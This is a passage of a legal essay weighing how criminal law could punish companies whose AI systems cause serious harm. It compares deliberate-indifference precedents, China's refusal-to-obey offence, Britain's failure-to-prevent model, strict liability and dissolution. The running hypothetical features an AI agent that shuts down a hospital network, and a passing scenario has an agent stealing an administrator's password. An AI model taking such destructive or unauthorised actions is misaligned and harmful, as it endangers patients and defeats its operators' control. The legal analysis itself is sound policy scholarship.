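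These theories would matter even more if the test reports had never reached the head of product. Diamantis's *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) would treat a company as knowing whatever its servers hold. That would stop companies from benefiting by not reading their logs, but it goes too far, because OpenAI would have "known" about the Medicare break-in on the day it happened, weeks before its staff found it. Perrier's *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) has a better test, based on how well a company can find and validate its own information. Under that test, a company would probably know about two reports in a folder of test results, but might not know about one line in a billion logs.

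### Requiring a pattern unless the danger was obvious

American civil rights law offers a model that explicitly relies on repeated incidents. Someone whose rights a police officer has violated cannot win damages from the city just because it employs the officer. The victim has to show that the city itself was at fault, for instance because it trained its officers badly.

In *City of Canton v. Harris* (1989), police in Ohio arrested Geraldine Harris and never called for medical help, though she repeatedly slumped to the floor at the station. The U.S. Supreme Court held that poor training makes a city liable only if it amounts to "deliberate indifference" to people's rights. Ignoring repeated violations can show this, but the Court left room for dangers that are obvious from the start. For example, a city that gives its officers guns and sends them to arrest fleeing suspects knows that they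 need to learn when they may shoot, so it can't wait for wrongful shootings before training them.

A legislature could write an AI offence along the same lines. Prosecutors would have to prove that the system caused serious harm and that the company was deliberately indifferent to the danger. They could prove indifference by showing either that the company knew about a pattern of similar incidents or that the danger was too obvious to need a warning.

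The best argument for this rule is that it gives companies a fair chance to correct dangers nobody foresaw. Even a careful company with a large fleet will have some accidents, as the invented delivery-robot figures showed, and the rule would not hold it criminally liable for the first unusual one. The rule would still cover a company that released something plainly dangerous.

*Connick v. Thompson* (2011) shows that courts may leave little of that protection in place. Prosecutors in New Orleans failed to disclose a laboratory report on a robber's blood that would have helped clear John Thompson, whose blood type was different. He spent 18 years in prison, 14 of them on death row for a separate murder, before an investigator found the report, which led to his release. A jury awarded him $14 million because the district attorney's office had not trained its staff to disclose such evidence.

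The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the award by five votes to four. In the ten years before Thompson's robbery trial, Louisiana courts had overturned four convictions because the same office had withheld evidence. The majority did not count these as similar violations, because none involved blood evidence, a laboratory report or any other scientific evidence. It also refused to treat the need for training as obvious, since prosecutors have been to law school and have a professional duty to know the rules.

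If a court applied *Connick* strictly to the hospital case, the near misses would not count toward a pattern, because they broke no law, hurt nobody and took place on simulated office networks. The shutdown wouldn't count either, because the justices said that later violations cannot give notice of earlier ones. A statute could avoid the first problem by counting near misses and defining similarity by cause. The prosecutor would then have two similar events before the death, and a court would still have to decide whether two are a pattern.

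She would do better to argue that the danger was obvious. An agent that can turn off a hospital's network is much like an officer with a gun. The maker could reply that it had trained the agent to ask first, just as New Orleans relied on its prosecutors' legal education. That reply is weaker because the agent had already failed twice and no professional body had examined it.

The main objection is that the first victims of an unfamiliar danger get no protection from the criminal law. Supporters can fairly reply that a company is least blameworthy when nobody could have foreseen the danger. But if judges read "obvious" as narrowly as the majority did in *Connick*, many companies would escape criminal liability for their first catastrophe. Legislators could reduce that risk by listing some obvious dangers in the statute, such as giving an agent unrestricted control of a hospital network or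 a power grid.

### Punishing refusal to obey an order

Article 286-1 of China's Criminal Law, in force since November 2015, makes it a crime for an online service to ignore a regulator. Prosecutors have to prove all of the following:

- The provider failed to perform a network-security duty under a law or administrative regulation.
- A regulator ordered it to correct the failure.
- It refused to do so.
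- Illegal information spread widely, a leak of users' data had serious consequences, evidence in a criminal case disappeared in serious circumstances, or there was some other serious circumstance.

Individuals face up to three years in prison. A court can fine a company and also punish the staff directly responsible. If the same conduct amounts to another crime, the court applies whichever provision carries the heavier punishment.

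In 2019 China's highest court and its top prosecution office explained what the last category covers. It includes damage to networks that provide public services, such as health care, if the damage seriously disrupts people's lives or work. It also includes refusing to comply after several orders within two years. Courts should consider whether the order was clear and reasonable and whether the provider could carry it out.

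An offence like this is much easier to prove than recklessness. Prosecutors need the order, the deadline and evidence that the company did not comply. They don't have to combine what three employees knew or persuade a jury that the danger was obvious. The company also knows exactly what it must do to avoid prosecution.

But the maker would escape conviction for the hospital death. No regulator knew about the near misses, so none had ordered the maker to do anything. If the maker had reported both, a regulator could have ordered it to remove the shutdown power from every hospital agent within 30 days. If the maker had then ignored the order and a shutdown had followed, prosecutors would have had a simple case. If the regulator had only told the maker to make the agent safe, the maker could have argued that nobody knew how to do that reliably.

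If refusing a regulator's order were an offence, the state could act before anyone was harmed, because a regulator can issue an order after a near miss. But the rule works only as well as the regulator does. The Federal Aviation Administration let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash, so a company in Boeing's position would have had no order to refuse. An AI regulator would need both reports of near misses and staff who could understand them, and it would have less to act on if a company tested less. The offence would therefore be useful in addition to another rule, but would not work well on its own.

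### Punishing failure to prevent one serious harm

Britain already convicts companies for failing to prevent certain crimes. Under section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, in force since September 2025, a large organisation is guilty if an employee, agent or other associate commits fraud intending to benefit it. Its managers need not have known. The organisation has a defence if it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

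The offence still requires a human fraudster, so Slabe's proposal of August 2026 replaces the requirement of an underlying crime with a requirement of harm. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a threshold set by statute and that the defendant had developed and deployed it. Deployment would include internal use, so the new offence could apply to tests like OpenAI's if they caused enough harm. The company would avoid conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to stop the system from causing such harm, or from materially assisting or encouraging it.

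Slabe finds American precedents for parts of this. Congress has made it a crime for a bank to willfully fail to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering, and in 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty over such a failure. The offence Slabe proposes, however, doesn't require willfulness.

The proposal's greatest strength is that it focuses the trial on what the company did about the danger. A prosecutor would not have to prove that an employee was guilty or that there was a second victim. The company would have to produce the evidence about its safeguards, and it alone has most of that evidence. The Hawley–Murphy bill would also make a developer's liability for hacking depend partly on whether its safeguards were reasonable.

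In the hospital case, a death would presumably be above the threshold, so the maker would have to defend its precautions. Its 100 clean runs sound reassuring but prove very little. The agent had shut down the network in one run out of 200. Even if the new instruction had made no difference at all, the chance of 100 clean runs in a row would have been

(199 ÷ 200)^100 ≈ 61%

The maker needed about 600 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the old fault if it was still there. At the old rate, an agent doing one such repair a night would have an 84% chance of shutting down the network within a year. The maker could also have denied the agent the power to shut down the whole network, which would have cost little and worked whether or not the agent obeyed instructions.

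A jury would probably reject the maker's defence. The defence would be much stronger if the maker had withheld that power and the agent had got it by stealing an administrator's password in a way no test had revealed. The near misses still matter under this rule because they show which precautions the maker should have considered. Without them the charge would be the same, but 100 clean runs might look like a reasonable precaution.

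Critics can fairly object that a jury unsure whether the company had been careful might still convict it. Slabe accepts that this is in substance a negligence offence with the burden reversed, and justifies it on the ground that the company controls the evidence. American constitutional law allows some shifting of this kind. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court let a state require a murder defendant to prove a partial defence of extreme emotional disturbance. Reversing the burden is also easier to accept for a company, which cannot go to prison, than for the head of product.

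"Reasonable" is harder to define when nobody knows how to make an agent reliably safe. If every company tests poorly, the maker could point out that it tested as much as its competitors. A statute or regulator could set minimum precautions for particular uses, but these would need frequent revision. Bant is also concerned that failure-to-prevent offences may express less condemnation than a finding that the company acted deliberately. That is a reason to keep more serious offences for companies that act deliberately.

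Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, would go further and apply strict liability offences to developers whose systems cause public harm or systemic risks. Under this rule, the maker would be guilty even if it had run 10,000 tests and taken away the agent's shutdown power. This would simplify trials and remove arguments about what was reasonable.

Slabe would use strict liability for matters such as missing a reporting deadline or skipping a required audit, and he is sympathetic to it in civil claims for compensation. He opposes it for the main offence because convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is supposed to express. He also argues that it could discourage useful work. In his view, society loses little if the law deters some transport of nuclear waste, which serves one purpose, but AI has far more beneficial uses. His first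 reason is more persuasive. The patient's family should get compensation however careful the maker was, but that does not justify convicting a careful maker of a crime.

His draft applies to a company that "developed and deployed" the system, which might not cover one that built a product on somebody else's model, as Alien Chat's developers did. Changing "and" to "or" would close this gap but could make the hospital a defendant too. The statute would then need to hold each company responsible only for precautions within its control. Florida's proposed law avoids the gap by covering businesses that own, control or distribute a system.

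Slabe concedes that offences like this rarely produce convictions, and says that the aim is to change how the industry behaves.

### Keeping the heaviest penalties for repetition

A legislature that makes the first serious harm a crime can still punish later ones more severely. New York's RAISE Act sets civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The legislature originally passed maximums of $10 million and $30 million. These penalties are for breaking the Act's own rules, such as failing to report an incident, not for the harm an AI system does. Even the $3 million maximum is small for a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

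In a September 2026 interview with the AI critic Gary Marcus, Fordham University law professor Zephyr Teachout called for the much harsher consequence of dissolving companies that repeatedly break the law. American states already have similar powers. New York's attorney general can ask a court to dissolve a New York company that does business in a "persistently fraudulent or illegal manner". In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, a court can revoke the charter of a company that abuses its corporate powers.

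A company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business, but not its own dissolution. But dissolving PG&E instead of fining it would have been difficult because millions of people needed its electricity the next day. Most customers of an AI company could switch to a competitor more easily, though a hospital that relied on its agents would need time to do so.

The strongest reason for caution about dissolving a company is that courts make mistakes. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice over the destruction of documents about its client Enron. The firm had to stop auditing public companies and soon collapsed. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction three years later, but by then little of the firm remained. The case supports requiring several final convictions before dissolving a company, even though appeals can take years, as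 mine-safety regulators have found.

Dissolution also might not remove the danger. The company's owners or a competitor could buy the model and release it again, much as a new operator can take over a mine and start with a clean record. The court would have to decide whether anyone may keep the model. Slabe mentions narrower orders that a criminal court could attach to a conviction, such as withdrawing a model or withholding one of its capabilities. After the hospital death, an order removing the agents' shutdown power would protect other patients much sooner than trying to dissolve the maker.
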